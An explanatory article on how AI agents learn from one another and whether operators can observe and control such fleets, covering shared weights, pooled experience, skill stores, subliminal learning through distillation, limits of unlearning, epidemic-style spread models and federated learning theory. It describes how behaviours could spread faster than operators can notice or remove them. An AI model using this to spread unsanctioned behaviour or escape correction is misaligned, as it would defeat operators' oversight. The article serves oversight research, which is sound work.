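# Collective learning among interacting AI agents: how it spreads, how fast it can be, and whether people can observe and control it

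## What it means for AI agents to learn from one another, and for people to observe and control it

Collective learning among AI agents is a change in the behaviour of a group of AI systems that comes from the systems passing on what they learn to one another. Suppose a company runs three hundred delivery robots in one city, and one morning a robot finds that the lane behind the station saves six minutes. If the robots share what they learn, the whole fleet knows the shortcut by evening, including robots that have never been near the station. If the lane runs past a school gate, sharing the route also spreads that problem across the fleet, possibly before the company knows the route exists.

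At least one real fleet has learned on about this timescale. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 two-armed robots that made 9,834 attempts to pack a phone, charger, cable, case and manual into a box between 10:37 and 18:30, with an hour's break. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table, but nobody gave the robots new demonstrations that day. A central program trained the robots' shared control model on their successful attempts and sent them updated versions as they worked. In tests on two robots that had contributed nothing to the training, the starting model packed the box correctly in 79.2% of trials and the final model in 98.3%.

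### Agents, policies and experience

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions over many steps to complete a task, such as a robot that packs a box or a language model that edits files and runs commands until a program works. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Part of the policy is stored in the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and part may be in written instructions that the agent reads as it works. Experience is the record of what an agent observed, what it did and what resulted, which a learner can use to improve a policy. For the packing robots, one piece of experience was one attempt, recorded as about 3,500 time steps of images and joint positions, 1.58 gigabytes in all, with a mark for success or failure. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agents, or the network they use, and is responsible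 for both.

Collective learning requires policies or experience to pass between agents. Two robots that negotiate who goes first through a doorway are coordinating, but neither has learned anything if their policies don't change. A thousand agents that each practise alone may all improve without learning from one another. One way to tell these cases apart is to cut the link between the agents. Coordination breaks down at once, solitary learners carry on as before, and collective learners keep what they have received but get nothing more from each other.

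IEEE's *Collective learning*, a reference entry from the engineers' association, uses a broader definition that includes repeated joint choice, in which agents exchange plans with their neighbours and revise them to meet a shared goal such as lower peak demand. This is closer to coordination than to learning, unless the agents' rules for choosing also change.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), an early comparison of solitary and sharing learners, simulated hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. Some hunters learned alone, while others shared what they could see, records of successful chases, or their policies. Sharing chases or policies made the hunters learn faster, but they ended up no better than the solitary ones. Sharing what they saw helped only if they could see far enough. The most short-sighted hunters did worse in training with a partner's reports than without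 them, but those with longer sight gained a lasting advantage, catching the prey in fewer steps than independent hunters in tests after training. When the task needed two hunters at once, partners who could sense each other also reached a level that independent hunters could not. So a population that learns faster by sharing will not necessarily perform better in the end; for the hunters, that depended on what they shared and on the task.

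### The case for building AI this way

*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a research programme on collective learning among many separate units, each with its own hardware close to its own sensors. Developers normally train a model, freeze it and then deploy it. These units would instead keep learning throughout their working lives, so there would be no finished version to test before release, and evaluation would have to continue during use. They would also share what they learn without anyone scheduling it, by broadcasting what they have found or requesting what they lack. The main benefits would be that no unit needs to repeat another's serious mistake, and that losing a few units does little harm to the collective.

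USC Viterbi, the engineering school, describes an experiment in which 102 agents each learned one task and then taught it to the others. This cut the total time by a factor of 101.5, after allowing for communication. The experiment is close to the most favourable case one could design, because the work divides into 102 separate tasks.

Soltoggio and colleagues also warn that an agent might acquire an illicit capability and spread it before people can intervene, and that terminating some of the agents might not remove it. As a safeguard, they favour a diversity of independent units with different goals over a few large central models. But they concede that a collective with no central governance may also leave it unclear who is responsible. It is hard to see how such a collective could fully achieve both diversity and clear responsibility.

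In robotics, the Cambridge professor Amanda Prorok makes a related case for a "mixture-of-robots", in which diverse specialists learn and work together (*Extending robot minds through collective learning*, Prorok, 2025). According to a university article (Gardner, 2025), Prorok objects that textbooks still picture AI as "a solitary machine confronting a non-social environment", and that a single general model for all robots needs disproportionately more data and energy for each gain. Such a model is also too big to run on the robot, so its answers come too slowly for fast control.

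The packing robots are a partial reply. They shared one model running on distant servers, which usually took a fifth to a quarter of a second to respond. Each response contained a short sequence of movements, so the robots could work with the delay. However, *Learning from Fleet Experience* covers five tabletop tasks on one type of robot, with a separate policy for each task. It does not test whether one general model could do the work of Prorok's specialists.

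### Four routes from one agent to another

A transfer route is the way learning passes between agents. The contact network is the graph of which agents can receive something from which others. Adoption occurs when an agent begins to act on a behaviour it has received. The reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of agents to which one adopter passes a behaviour in a population that does not yet have it. The behaviour tends to spread if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one.

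The most direct way for agents to learn from one another is to copy or average their weights. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes thousands of identical digital agents that look at different data and pool what they learn "by averaging their weight changes". Federated learning is similar. Each phone or hospital trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. The agents generally need the same network design, or at least compatible parts. Training takes time, but once an agent loads the new weights, its whole policy changes in one step, and the change lasts beyond the run until somebody overwrites it. A person can then inspect only a version number and a very large file of numbers. Comparing two such files can show a person that the policy changed, but very little about what the agent will now do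 differently.

Agents can instead pool their experience and train a learner on it. The packing robots did this. When a robot failed, the program took up to three seconds of observations from just before the failure, searched every robot's successful attempts for similar stretches, and trained on those stretches more often. In a test with 16 robots, success fell from 86.7% to 64.2% without that search. The timing of updates also mattered. Success was 86.7% when the new policy was sent out every 500 training steps, 80.0% at every 1,500 steps, and 75.0% at every 100 steps. The most frequent updates possibly did worst because too little experience built up under each version. Fleets of eight robots ended below their starting point on two of the tasks.

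Pooling experience leaves the most complete record. Each of the fleet's records identified the robot's control process and the attempt, and each reply from the servers included the policy version it was based on. An operator can therefore see what went into the training, but not which attempt produced which habit. Pooling does not always involve training. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), "producer" agents store records of past runs in a shared repository and "consumer" agents look them up when they face a new task, so a record can take effect at the next lookup.

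That repository is a shared store, which is any place that several agents can read from and write to, whether or not anyone intended it for communication. Agents can also save notes and skills in a shared store. A skill is a written procedure, often with code, that an agent can load to perform a kind of task.

In *SkillClaw*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system at Alibaba and tested it with eight simulated users over six days. The system collects the agents' work sessions during the day. Each night, another agent compares the successful sessions with the failed ones, and rewrites skills or adds new ones. The system then tests these candidates and gives the accepted ones to all agents the next day. The underlying model's weights never change, and users see none of the process. Ma and colleagues argue that the skill pool cannot degrade, because the system accepts only improvements.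 This depends on the reliability of the nightly check, in which a language model compares results on tasks from the day before.

A written skill lasts longer than the agent that wrote it, and a person can read it. To trace where it came from, people need its provenance, the record of where a learned behaviour originated and which agents took it up. *OpenKAGE* (2026), a system for groups of agents that learn over long periods, copies skills word for word and lets only a skill's author revise or retire it. But every few days a program consolidates all the agents' ordinary notes, which presumably makes the origin of a blended note harder to recover. An agent may also receive a skill without adopting it, because *OpenKAGE* gives every agent the code of every skill but shows it descriptions only of the twenty with the best records and any that fit its current goal.

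The remaining route is imitation, in which one agent sees only what another produces. An agent that reads a colleague's answer and copies it changes immediately, but the change ends with the run unless something saves it. Imitation has a lasting effect through distillation, in which developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Distillation is slower, and a person can read all the training data, but reading it may not reveal what the student will learn. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes subliminal learning with an example in which a teacher is instructed to be obsessed with cats but writes only continuations of number sequences. When developers train a student on those numbers, the student sometimes develops a preference for cats.

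Researchers dispute how general this effect is. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original animal experiment but found uneven results across other traits, tasks and models. The cat paper attributes the effect to one training method, LoRA, which adjusts a small set of add-on weights. Because LoRA is inexpensive and widely used, many fleets would be exposed even if the effect were limited to it.

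### Learning in weights and learning in text

The four routes end in two places. Learning either changes an agent's weights or changes text that the agent reads while its weights stay fixed. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) has a formula that puts both in one line. Slightly simplified, the agent draws its next action $a$ from

$$a \sim \pi_{\theta+\Delta}(\,\cdot \mid q, h, m),$$

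where $\pi$ is the policy, $\theta$ the base weights, $\Delta$ a small adjustment to them, $q$ the task, $h$ the working context and $m$ the written memory. A new note changes $m$. Training changes $\theta$ or $\Delta$.

Learning through text is usually faster than learning through weight updates. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) argues that weight updates take too much time and computation for learning on the fly, whereas a stored note works as soon as it enters the prompt. The formula comes from a system designed to avoid this problem by updating only $\Delta$, within a single run. Still, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most deployed agents keep their memories in external stores that people can inspect. The usual way to improve text memory is to ask a language model to revise its notes, but *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information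 Retrieval* (2026) points out that little theory explains when repeated revision improves the notes and when it only rephrases them.

The difference matters most when an operator wants to undo something the agents have learned. If the delivery robots' shortcut is a line in a shared file, the operator can delete the line, and the next robot to load the file plans its route without it. If training on trips through the lane has put the shortcut into the weights, there is no line to delete, and deleting the trip records does nothing because the robots do not consult them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) makes the point that when a written lesson and a weight change carry the same know-how, an operator can delete, attribute and roll back only the written lesson.

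Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a model's weights after training. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the term too loosely and calls for a strict definition, under which a model trained on data $D$ and made to forget a part $F$ should be (approximately) indistinguishable from one trained on $D$ without $F$. The model must then also lose any useful ability that came from $F$. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) stresses that somebody has to identify $F$ first, and an operator who has just noticed an odd habit in a fleet may have no idea which experience taught it. Even then the knowledge may survive. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) warns that further training may change only how a model retrieves a fact, so that a rephrased question brings it back. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls current solutions immature.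 An operator who kept an older copy of the weights can go back to it, but loses everything the fleet has learned since.

Deleting text can take more than deleting one file, because agents write new memories from old ones. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation, and deleting an original message left the derived ones in place. The same paper found that mem0, a widely known memory package, copied the text of deleted memories into a history table. Skills and cached outputs can also stay in use after their source is gone, according to *MEMOREPAIR* (2026). The remedy is to record provenance. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a system that records which sources each summary drew on can retire or rebuild every summary that used a deleted source. But if agents have acted on a bad note and a learner has trained on those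 runs, the lesson is in the learner's weights, and cleaning up the text won't remove it from there.

### Watching and steering something that learns

Observability and controllability are terms from control engineering. A system is observable if the operator can work out its internal state from the available measurements, and controllable if the available inputs can move it to a chosen state.

Suppose a town council has car counters on a dozen streets and sets the traffic lights. The road network is observable from those counters if an hour of counts, together with knowledge of how traffic flows from street to street, is enough to work out how many cars are on all the other streets. It is controllable through the lights if some sequence of signals would turn the present jam into a pattern the council has chosen. A network can have one property without the other. For example, cameras on every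 corner would show the council where the cars are but give it no way to direct them. Engineers have formal tests for both properties, and the simplest assume that the rule by which cars move from street to street stays the same.

Now suppose the drivers learn from one another. They trade shortcuts, and when the council retimes a light to clear one street, they find a way round it and tell each other. Yesterday's traffic counts are then out of date because the drivers have changed their habits. Worse, the drivers learn partly from the council's own intervention.

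This problem is more severe for a population of AI agents, because the state that the operator needs to know includes the agents' policies. In the packing fleet, different robots could be running different versions of the policy at the same time. When skills were updated nightly, a test that an agent passed on Monday covered only the skills it had that day. An operator can copy every weight and file, which no council can do with its drivers' minds, but having a complete copy is not the same as being able to predict what the agents will do.

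The contact network can also change over time. *Fluid thinking about collective intelligence* (Werfel, 2026) contrasts systems with fixed neighbours, such as sensor networks, with mobile robots that may meet once and never again. If agents share a store, they don't even need to be running at the same time, since one can read a note left by another that stopped running weeks ago.

### What kinds of evidence there are

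Researchers can use mathematical theory to work out how fast a behaviour must spread, or whether an operator can steer a population at all, provided that the theory's assumptions hold. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026), for instance, derives equations for the average policy and the diversity of policies among simple mobile robots that compare rewards with their neighbours and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents copy one another in that way.

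Experiments give the best evidence about causes because researchers can run the same population with and without sharing, but some comparisons change more than one thing at once. In the packing study, each robot practised for a fixed time, so a larger fleet also had more data, and the gain from 16 robots to 96 doesn't show the effect of fleet size alone. Field studies of open agent communities show what agents do when no experimenter has arranged the population, but in these studies researchers find it much harder to tell whether one agent learned from another or both had the same training.

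Incident investigations, such as those into the message boards of OpenAI's agents in 2026, can trace a single chain of events in detail. They provide little evidence of how common such events are, because an investigation starts only after somebody notices something. Network operators' practices are evidence of which measurements and controls exist in working systems. A stop button may well halt every agent on the network but leave what they learned in a file that the next agents will read.

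## Theory: how fast a better policy can spread and a group improve

### Spread by copying

The simplest models of spread come from epidemiology. They count how many agents have a behaviour and ignore whether it is any good. Let $i$ be the share of agents that have adopted it, and let $\beta$ be the number of other agents to which each adopter passes it per hour while it is still rare. As the behaviour spreads, more of those transfers go to agents that already have it, and only the fraction $1-i$ produces a new adopter. This gives the logistic equation,

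$$\frac{di}{dt}=\beta i(1-i).$$

If one of 1,000 agents starts with the behaviour and each adopter successfully passes it on once per hour, the solution is $i(t)=1/(1+999e^{-t})$, with $t$ in hours. After three hours only about 20 agents have the behaviour, and an operator could easily take it for a local quirk. Half the agents have it after $\ln 999\approx 6.9$ hours, and 99% after 11.5 hours. With a million agents, reaching half takes 13.8 hours, only twice as long, because the time grows with the logarithm of the population.

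The slow start disappears if agents learn from a shared store instead of from one another. If each agent reads the store once an hour on average and adopts what it finds, half of the agents will have adopted a new entry after 42 minutes, however many agents there are.

Agents also drop behaviours, for example when a run ends or somebody overwrites a file. If adopters drop the behaviour at rate $\gamma$ per hour, the equation becomes

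$$\frac{di}{dt}=\beta i(1-i)-\gamma i.$$

While the behaviour is rare, $1-i$ is close to one and the share of adopters grows at the rate $\beta-\gamma$, so the behaviour spreads only if $\beta>\gamma$. An adopter keeps it for $1/\gamma$ hours on average and passes it on $\beta$ times an hour, so the reproduction number is $\beta/\gamma$, which is above one when $\beta>\gamma$. If adopters pass the behaviour on once an hour and keep it for two hours on average, the reproduction number is 2 and the share of adopters settles at $1-\gamma/\beta$, or half the agents. If they keep it for only 48 minutes on average, the number is 0.8 and the behaviour dies out.

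This equation assumes that an agent can pick up a behaviour again after dropping it. Epidemiologists call this the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible). *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a standard review, covers it alongside the SIR model, in which whoever recovers stays immune. The SIS model fits an agent that loses a note when its run ends and may read it again later, while the SIR model fits an agent that a developer has patched to reject the note. In the SIR model the behaviour always dies out, but with a reproduction number of 2 it reaches about 80% of the agents first.

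### What hubs do to the threshold

So far we have assumed that any agent could reach any other. In most contact networks, a few agents have far more contacts than the rest, which makes spreading easier. Let $\lambda$ be the number of times an adopter would pass the behaviour along a given link before dropping it. If every agent has $k$ contacts, the behaviour spreads when $\lambda$ exceeds the threshold $1/k$.

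Now take 900 agents with 4 contacts each and 100 hubs with 40 each. The average is 7.6 contacts. In a network where every agent had that average number, the threshold would be $1/7.6$, or about 0.13. But the hubs, a tenth of the agents, hold 4,000 of the 7,600 link ends. A behaviour that travels along a random link therefore arrives at a hub more than half the time, and the agent it reaches has on average $\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle = 174.4/7.6\approx 23$ contacts, where the angle brackets mean an average over all agents. The threshold becomes

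$$\lambda_c=\frac{\langle k\rangle}{\langle k^2\rangle}\approx 0.04.$$

A behaviour with $\lambda=0.08$ would die out in the even network but spread in the one with hubs, even though agents in both have the same average number of contacts. A popular shared store works like an extreme hub, since every agent that uses it is one step away from all the others.

The formula is an approximation that treats the links as if they were reshuffled at every moment and uses only each agent's number of contacts. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) showed that it can be badly wrong on networks whose links stay fixed. In the SIS model, the threshold falls towards zero as the network grows, provided that its largest hub grows too, even in networks where the formula predicts a threshold well above zero. This happens because a large hub and its contacts can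 keep passing the behaviour back to one another after any of them drops it. In the SIR model, nobody adopts twice, and the threshold vanishes only in networks with the most extreme hubs.

These models also treat each contact as a separate chance of adoption. If agents instead adopted a skill only after seeing three others use it, a single adopter could never start the spread. Researchers also have to measure $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for language-model agents, because the theory does not supply their values.

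### Copying whoever does better

These equations don't distinguish better policies from worse ones. A model needs rewards to do that, and Gerhard Jung and colleagues built one for simple microrobots in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*. In its simplest version, an agent's policy is one number, its mobility, which sets how fast it drifts under a constant push. The group's goal is to drift at a target speed. Each agent's memory is a running average of its recent speed. The agent computes its reward from this memory, and the reward is higher the closer the average is to the target.

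When neighbouring agents $i$ and $n$ compare rewards, $i$ becomes the teacher with probability

$$p=\tfrac12\bigl(1+\tanh[\alpha(R_i-R_n)]\bigr),$$

and otherwise $n$ does. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much a difference in reward counts. If the rewards are equal, the choice of teacher is a coin toss. If $\alpha$ times the difference is 1, the better agent teaches 88% of the time, so roughly one lesson in eight still goes the wrong way. The student copies the teacher's policy and also its memory, which means that it takes over a record of results it never had. Jung and colleagues chose this rule so that the student's reward would match its new policy at once. Policies also change at random by small amounts, which the model calls mutation.

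To follow the whole population, the theory replaces each agent's own reward with an effective reward $\bar R(P)$, the average reward that agents with policy $P$ compute from their memories. If $\phi(P)$ is the share of agents with policy $P$, then, under some simplifying assumptions,

$$\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial t}=\Lambda\bigl[\bar R(P)-\langle\bar R\rangle\bigr]\phi+D\,\frac{\partial^2\phi}{\partial P^2}.$$

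Here $\Lambda$ combines $\alpha$ with how often agents teach one another, $\langle\bar R\rangle$ is the population's average reward, and $D$ is the mutation rate. Policies with above-average rewards become more common and the rest become rarer, while mutation spreads the population over a wider range of policies. Apart from the mutation term, this is the replicator equation that biologists use for natural selection.

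If the effective reward has a single smooth peak at $P^*$, two equations are enough for the average policy $\mu$ and its variance $\sigma^2$, which measures the population's diversity:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt}=-\lambda_0(\mu-P^*)\sigma^2,\qquad \frac{d\sigma^2}{dt}=-\lambda_0\sigma^4+2D.$$

The learning rate $\lambda_0$ is $\Lambda$ multiplied by the sharpness of the peak. The average policy moves towards the peak at a speed proportional to the diversity $\sigma^2$. If all the agents have the same policy, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the average does not move, because copying an identical neighbour changes nothing. Copying also reduces diversity, which slows further learning. Without mutation, if the distance to the peak halves in time $\tau$, it takes $9\tau$ to shrink to a tenth and $99\tau$ to a hundredth.

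Simulations with 16,000 agents agreed well with the theory. The target policy was 2 and the average policy started at 3. In one run the agents began with widely varying policies, so some already had nearly the right one and the others only had to copy it. With the simulation's settings, the theory gives a learning time of 25, in units of the time over which an agent's memory averages. In another run all the agents began with the same policy and had to wait for mutation to produce a better one, which raises the learning time to about 1,100. A company that deploys thousands of copies of one model starts close to this second case, at least until the copies' work gives them different experience. More mutation would shorten the longer learning time, but it would also keep more of the agents some way from the best policy. Quadrupling $D$ halves that time and doubles the variance that remains at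 the end.

Noisy rewards can shift the policy that the population settles on. In this model the reward falls with the square of the distance from the target, so an agent whose remembered speed fluctuates does worse on average than a steady one with the same mean. When the amount of noise depends on the policy, the population drifts towards less noisy policies. In a second example, with a target of 2, faster agents also fluctuated more. The theory predicts an average of 1.95 when memories have an averaging time of 1, and 1.5 when they are a tenth as long. No agent malfunctions, and an operator who saw only the final policy would have trouble telling this compromise from the optimum.

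Faster teaching did not always speed up learning. When agents taught one another faster than their memories could update, an agent whose remembered speed matched the target by luck was likely to become a teacher. It passed on both its mediocre policy and its remembered speed, so its students also looked successful and went on to teach others. At the highest teaching rate, five times the rate at which memories updated, results varied widely between runs, some populations split into two groups, and on average the agents had not settled on the target even after 5,000 time units. In a variant of the second example in which students kept their own memories, the teaching rate affected how long the population took to learn but no longer affected its final state. Language-model agents could have a similar problem with misleading records if they share a skill together with its success rate and count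 the old rate as evidence that the skill works in a new setting.

The mathematics holds best when a difference in reward only slightly changes which agent teaches. Jung and colleagues note that many real robot swarms are closer to the opposite extreme, where the best performer almost always teaches, and that this may amplify noise in the rewards. Unlike most learning systems, their agents also never improve through their own trial and error.

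### How much faster N agents learn than one

In federated reinforcement learning, agents learn from their own trials. As in other federated learning, a server combines what they send it, in this case by averaging their estimates of how much reward to expect.

The main result is linear speedup, meaning that $N$ agents reach a given accuracy in $1/N$ of the time one agent would need. This happens because averaging $N$ independent estimates divides the variance of their random error by $N$, which is also why larger opinion polls are more accurate. If one agent would need a million trials, 100 agents need about 10,000 each, so pooling saves time but does not reduce the total number of trials. At any given moment, the typical error falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so doubling the number of agents from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts it by about 29%.

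Linear speedup is harder to prove for learning agents than for a poll, because each agent's successive observations depend on one another and the agents' estimates diverge between averaging rounds. *Federated Stochastic Approximation under Markov Noise and Heterogeneity* (2022) proved it under both conditions for three standard algorithms. *Federated TD Learning over Finite-Rate Erasure Channels* (2023) proved a similar speedup for agents that send rounded updates over a channel that randomly loses messages.

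Agents that learn together do need some contact, because those that seldom communicate act on stale policies. According to *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the resulting bias may destroy the usual guarantee that an agent's average loss per episode, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. The paper's algorithm keeps that guarantee while the amount of communication grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, so going from a thousand episodes to a million roughly doubles it.

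The agents' environments must also be similar, which is a harder condition to meet. Suppose delivery robots in a hilly city share their estimates with robots in flat ones. Averaging still cancels the random errors, but it moves the hilly robots' estimates towards a value that is wrong for them. Suppose each trial has a noise variance of 100, and the best value for a hilly robot differs by 0.5 from the pooled value. After 100 trials, a robot that learns alone has an expected squared error of 1, while pooling with 99 others gives $0.01+0.25=0.26$. After 10,000 trials each, the error is 0.01 for the robot learning alone but still about 0.25 for the pooled estimate. Pooling reduces this robot's expected error for about the first 400 trials and increases it afterwards.

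*Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (Mangold, Berthier and Moulines, 2025) analyzes such mixed fleets for SARSA, a classic method in which an agent evaluates its policy and improves it as it goes. It measures how different the environments are by the largest gap between any two agents in what an action leads to, and the largest gap in what it earns. Earlier work on the same method had found a bias that no amount of training removed. The 2025 paper identifies the exact point to which the shared policy converges and shows linear speedup on the way there, up to smaller correction terms. That point solves the average of all the agents' equations, so it may not be the right answer for any one of them. *Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the same limitation. It obtains an $N$-fold speedup without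 bias from differing environments, but "without bias" here means converging to the policy with the best average reward across all the environments, which may not be the best policy for any one of them.

The usual remedy is to share only part of what the agents learn, which must be useful to all of them, and let each agent fit the rest to its own environment. *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation* (2026) describes this choice as a balance between bias from shared knowledge that may not fit and noise from small local samples.

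Differences between agents can also help a group learn. *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning* (2023) is about agents that explore different parts of the same environment. Together they can cover situations that no single agent visits often enough to learn about.

These theorems are better evidence of how the benefit depends on $N$, noise and differences between environments than of how fast a fleet of language-model agents will improve. Most of them treat the value of an action as a table entry or a weighted sum of known features. With a weighted sum, averaging two agents' weights gives exactly the average of their predictions, which isn't guaranteed for large neural networks. Mangold and colleagues also have to assume that the policy changes very little when the estimates change. With two actions and an environment where the past stops mattering after one step, their condition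 allows the best-looking action to be at most about 0.3% more likely than the other, so the agent can act on what it has learned far less than a useful robot would need to. The constants are worst-case ones, though, and the paper's own simulations did show the linear speedup.

### The argument from digital copies

People cannot average what they know, which Hinton attributes to their hardware. A brain-like analog computer learns to exploit the quirks of its own components, so its weights would be useless in another machine and its knowledge is lost when that machine fails. Another computer can acquire that knowledge only by imitating the first one's outputs, which is slow, as teaching is. Digital models run identically on any suitable chip, so copies can exchange weight changes directly. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

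Hinton's explanation applies to training, when developers keep the copies synchronised, but a model normally stopped learning once a company released it. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, considered this the main obstacle to AGI (for Patel, roughly, AI that could automate nearly all knowledge work). The models of mid-2025 could pick up a user's preferences during a session but lost them when it ended. Patel argued that written notes were a poor substitute for continued learning, because nobody learns the saxophone by reading a previous beginner's notes.

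In the same essay, Patel argues that if models learned on the job, copies working throughout the economy would each learn a different job and combine what they learned. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks such a system might in effect become a superintelligence without any further improvement in algorithms. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

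A later essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, describes a base model that its developer updates every day from millions of work sessions. Whoever has the best model would attract the most demanding work, learn more from it and pull further ahead. The essay says that merging all the separately trained copies back into the main model may be harder than updating one customer's copy, but predicts that developers will solve this in time. The theory above suggests why merging could be hard. Hinton's copies start from the same weights and synchronise often, whereas a copy that has spent six months in a law firm and one that has spent six months in a hospital have had time to drift apart, and averaging them may suit neither workplace. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* mentions another possibility, suggested by the researcher Beren Millidge,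 in which specialised agents would bring what they had learned back to a central model and developers would train that model on all of it in batches.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, disagrees with Patel that any of this is needed. It argues that longer context and good retrieval of past records will produce systems that look just like continual learners. If so, pooling is easy, because agents can share text immediately and without merging weights. Patel replies that summaries lose too much. In Patel's own use, a coding agent often undid an improvement after summarizing the session, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement. Both could be right about different kinds of work, since a sentence can capture a rule about a company's invoices but probably not how a robot has learned to handle a stiff cardboard flap.

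### Duplicated effort

Even with perfect merging, returns would diminish as copies were added. In the December 2025 essay, Patel doubts that the millionth AI consultant would learn anything important that the other 999,999 had missed, and suspects that learning from deployment follows a power law in the number of copies. If the number of distinct lessons grew with the square root of the number of copies, for example, 100 times as many copies would find only ten times as many lessons.

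How bad this is depends on how common the lessons are. Suppose a million agents each complete one session a day. About 100 of them will encounter a problem that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, and 99 of those encounters add little. A problem that occurs once in ten million sessions will appear about once every ten days, compared with about once every 27 years among a thousand agents. So very large populations have the greatest advantage in learning from rare events. This could matter a good deal for safety, since serious failures are often rare.

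Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and linear speedup requires independent errors. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 1,000 agents reduces error about as much as averaging ten independent ones, and adding another million would hardly help. Fleet operators therefore have a practical reason to vary their agents' models, tools or instructions, apart from the need for diversity in Jung and colleagues' equations.

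Patel also doubts that the leading company would dominate the market. Earlier advantages of this kind, such as having more chat users, did little to reduce competition, and Patel expects rivals to figure out and copy any early form of continual learning.

### Agreeing too early

Fast sharing can also make a group settle on a poor solution. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated agents that worked on a complex problem and copied more successful agents. Networks that passed information quickly did better in the short run but worse in the long run. Poorly connected groups searched more thoroughly.

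For example, suppose a hundred agents are designing delivery schemes. One has a van scheme that scores 60 and cannot improve. Another has a bicycle scheme that scores 40 but gains five points a day until it reaches 90. If every agent copies the best scheme each evening, the bicycle scheme disappears after the first day. If the agents stand in a ring and each sees only its two neighbours, the van scheme spreads to two more agents a day. After five days it has reached ten others. If the agent with the bicycle scheme is not one of them, its scheme now scores 65 and starts to spread.

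Jung and colleagues' equations for the mean and variance assume a single peak, so they leave out this danger. With one peak, losing diversity only slows the population's improvement. When there are several peaks, a population that has gathered around a low one may never leave it, because small mutations lead only to worse policies.

In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups of 16 people a complex problem and varied who was connected to whom. Members of tightly clustered networks gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. It might therefore be better to let agents share observations freely and conclusions more slowly. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models groups whose members can copy one another or collaborate, combining their perspectives to find solutions that none could reach alone. Sparse networks did best when members mostly copied,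 and dense ones when they mostly collaborated. Well-connected groups could get the benefits of both if they collaborated first and copied later.

Averaging weight changes falls between copying and collaborating. It is more than copying a winner, because every agent's data contributes to the result. But after each round all the agents have the same policy, so any variety has to come from what they do before the next round. This may partly explain why the packing robots did worst with the most frequent updates.

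### Tasks with slow feedback

Adding agents increases the number of attempts, but each result still takes as long to arrive. Suppose a policy needs 20 revisions, each based on the results of the last. If results arrive after a minute, the revisions take 20 minutes plus computing time. If they arrive after three months, as they might for a sales strategy or a crop, the revisions take five years. A thousand agents can try a thousand variants in each round and choose the best, which may reduce the number of rounds needed, but each round still lasts three months. Patel makes the same point about office work, where an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly, which makes training on such tasks slow and expensive.

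Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of data would slow progress but not stop it. Today's methods might need millions of examples of every job, but AI systems doing AI research inside a data centre could invent a learning method that needs far fewer before they start learning the jobs. Patel found this implausible in December 2025, arguing that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn was unlikely to discover how such learning works. They disagree about whether AI systems would need that ability to do the research or could gain it through the research. In either case, needing fewer examples would reduce the number of three-month trials, but a trial that involves growing a crop would still last the growing season.

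Operators can shorten the wait by judging policies on an early signal, such as a simulation or a customer's rating on the first day. Agents can then compare and copy policies within hours. But the population learns whatever produces a good early signal, and if that signal is misleading, a bad policy can reach every agent months before the first real result comes in.

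## Theory: when a network of learners can be observed and steered

The equations for spread describe what a population does when nobody intervenes. An operator also needs to know whether they can infer what the agents have learned from the available measurements, and whether they can change it with the available inputs. Since the 1960s, control engineers have had exact tests for both in systems that follow simple, known rules. Agents that learn violate some of these assumptions, but the tests still help explain why such agents are hard to observe and steer.

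### Kalman's tests

The standard model describes how the state of a network changes from one time step to the next:

$$x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bu(t),\qquad y(t)=Cx(t).$$

In the simplest case, $x$ lists one number for each of $n$ agents. The matrix $A$ describes the contact network. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how strongly agent $j$'s present state affects agent $i$'s next one. The operator applies inputs $u$ to the agents specified by $B$ and takes measurements $y$ from the agents specified by $C$.

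Rudolf Kalman's test for controllability puts several matrices side by side:

$$[\,B\;\;AB\;\;A^2B\;\cdots\;A^{n-1}B\,].$$

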